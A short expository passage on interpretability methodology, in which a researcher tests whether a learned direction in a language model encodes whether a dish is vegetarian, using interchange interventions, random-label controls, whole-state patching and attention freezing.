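On new dishes described in new sentences, the IIA is still 94%. When the researcher gives each ingredient a fixed random label and repeats the search, the IIA is only 57%, and the best score in 20 untrained copies of the model is 55%. The swap also leaves the answers to "Is it served hot?" and "Does it contain gluten?" unchanged in 93% of cases. So the direction isn't an accident of the training pairs, the search can't fit arbitrary labels, and the swap doesn't replace the whole dish.

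The researcher then patches the whole hidden state at "rice". This moves the answer by 3% of the total effect, indistinguishable from zero, and patching another word along with it makes no difference. Swapping only the learned direction moves the answer by 80% of the total effect, but this falls to 5% when the researcher holds the later attention weights fixed. The swap apparently makes a later head attend to "rice" when it would normally get the information from "beef". The direction may be useful for steering the model, but the researcher should drop the claim that the model uses it to decide whether a dish is vegetarian.

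A second search, at "beef" in layer 6, finds a better candidate. Whole-state patching there moves the answer by 0.70 times the total effect, and the learned direction moves it by 0.85 times. The researcher also calculates, without using any swaps, the direction to which the later heads are most sensitive, and its effect is 0.66. One earlier MLP writes clearly different values along that direction for meat and for vegetables. The learned direction's excess of 0.15 over whole-state patching is not further evidence, but the other results suggest that the model does pass information this way. The researcher may still have mislabeled that information, because the swap at this site also changes the answer to "Is the main ingredient expensive?" in 70% of cases. The direction probably carries something broader than whether the dish is vegetarian.
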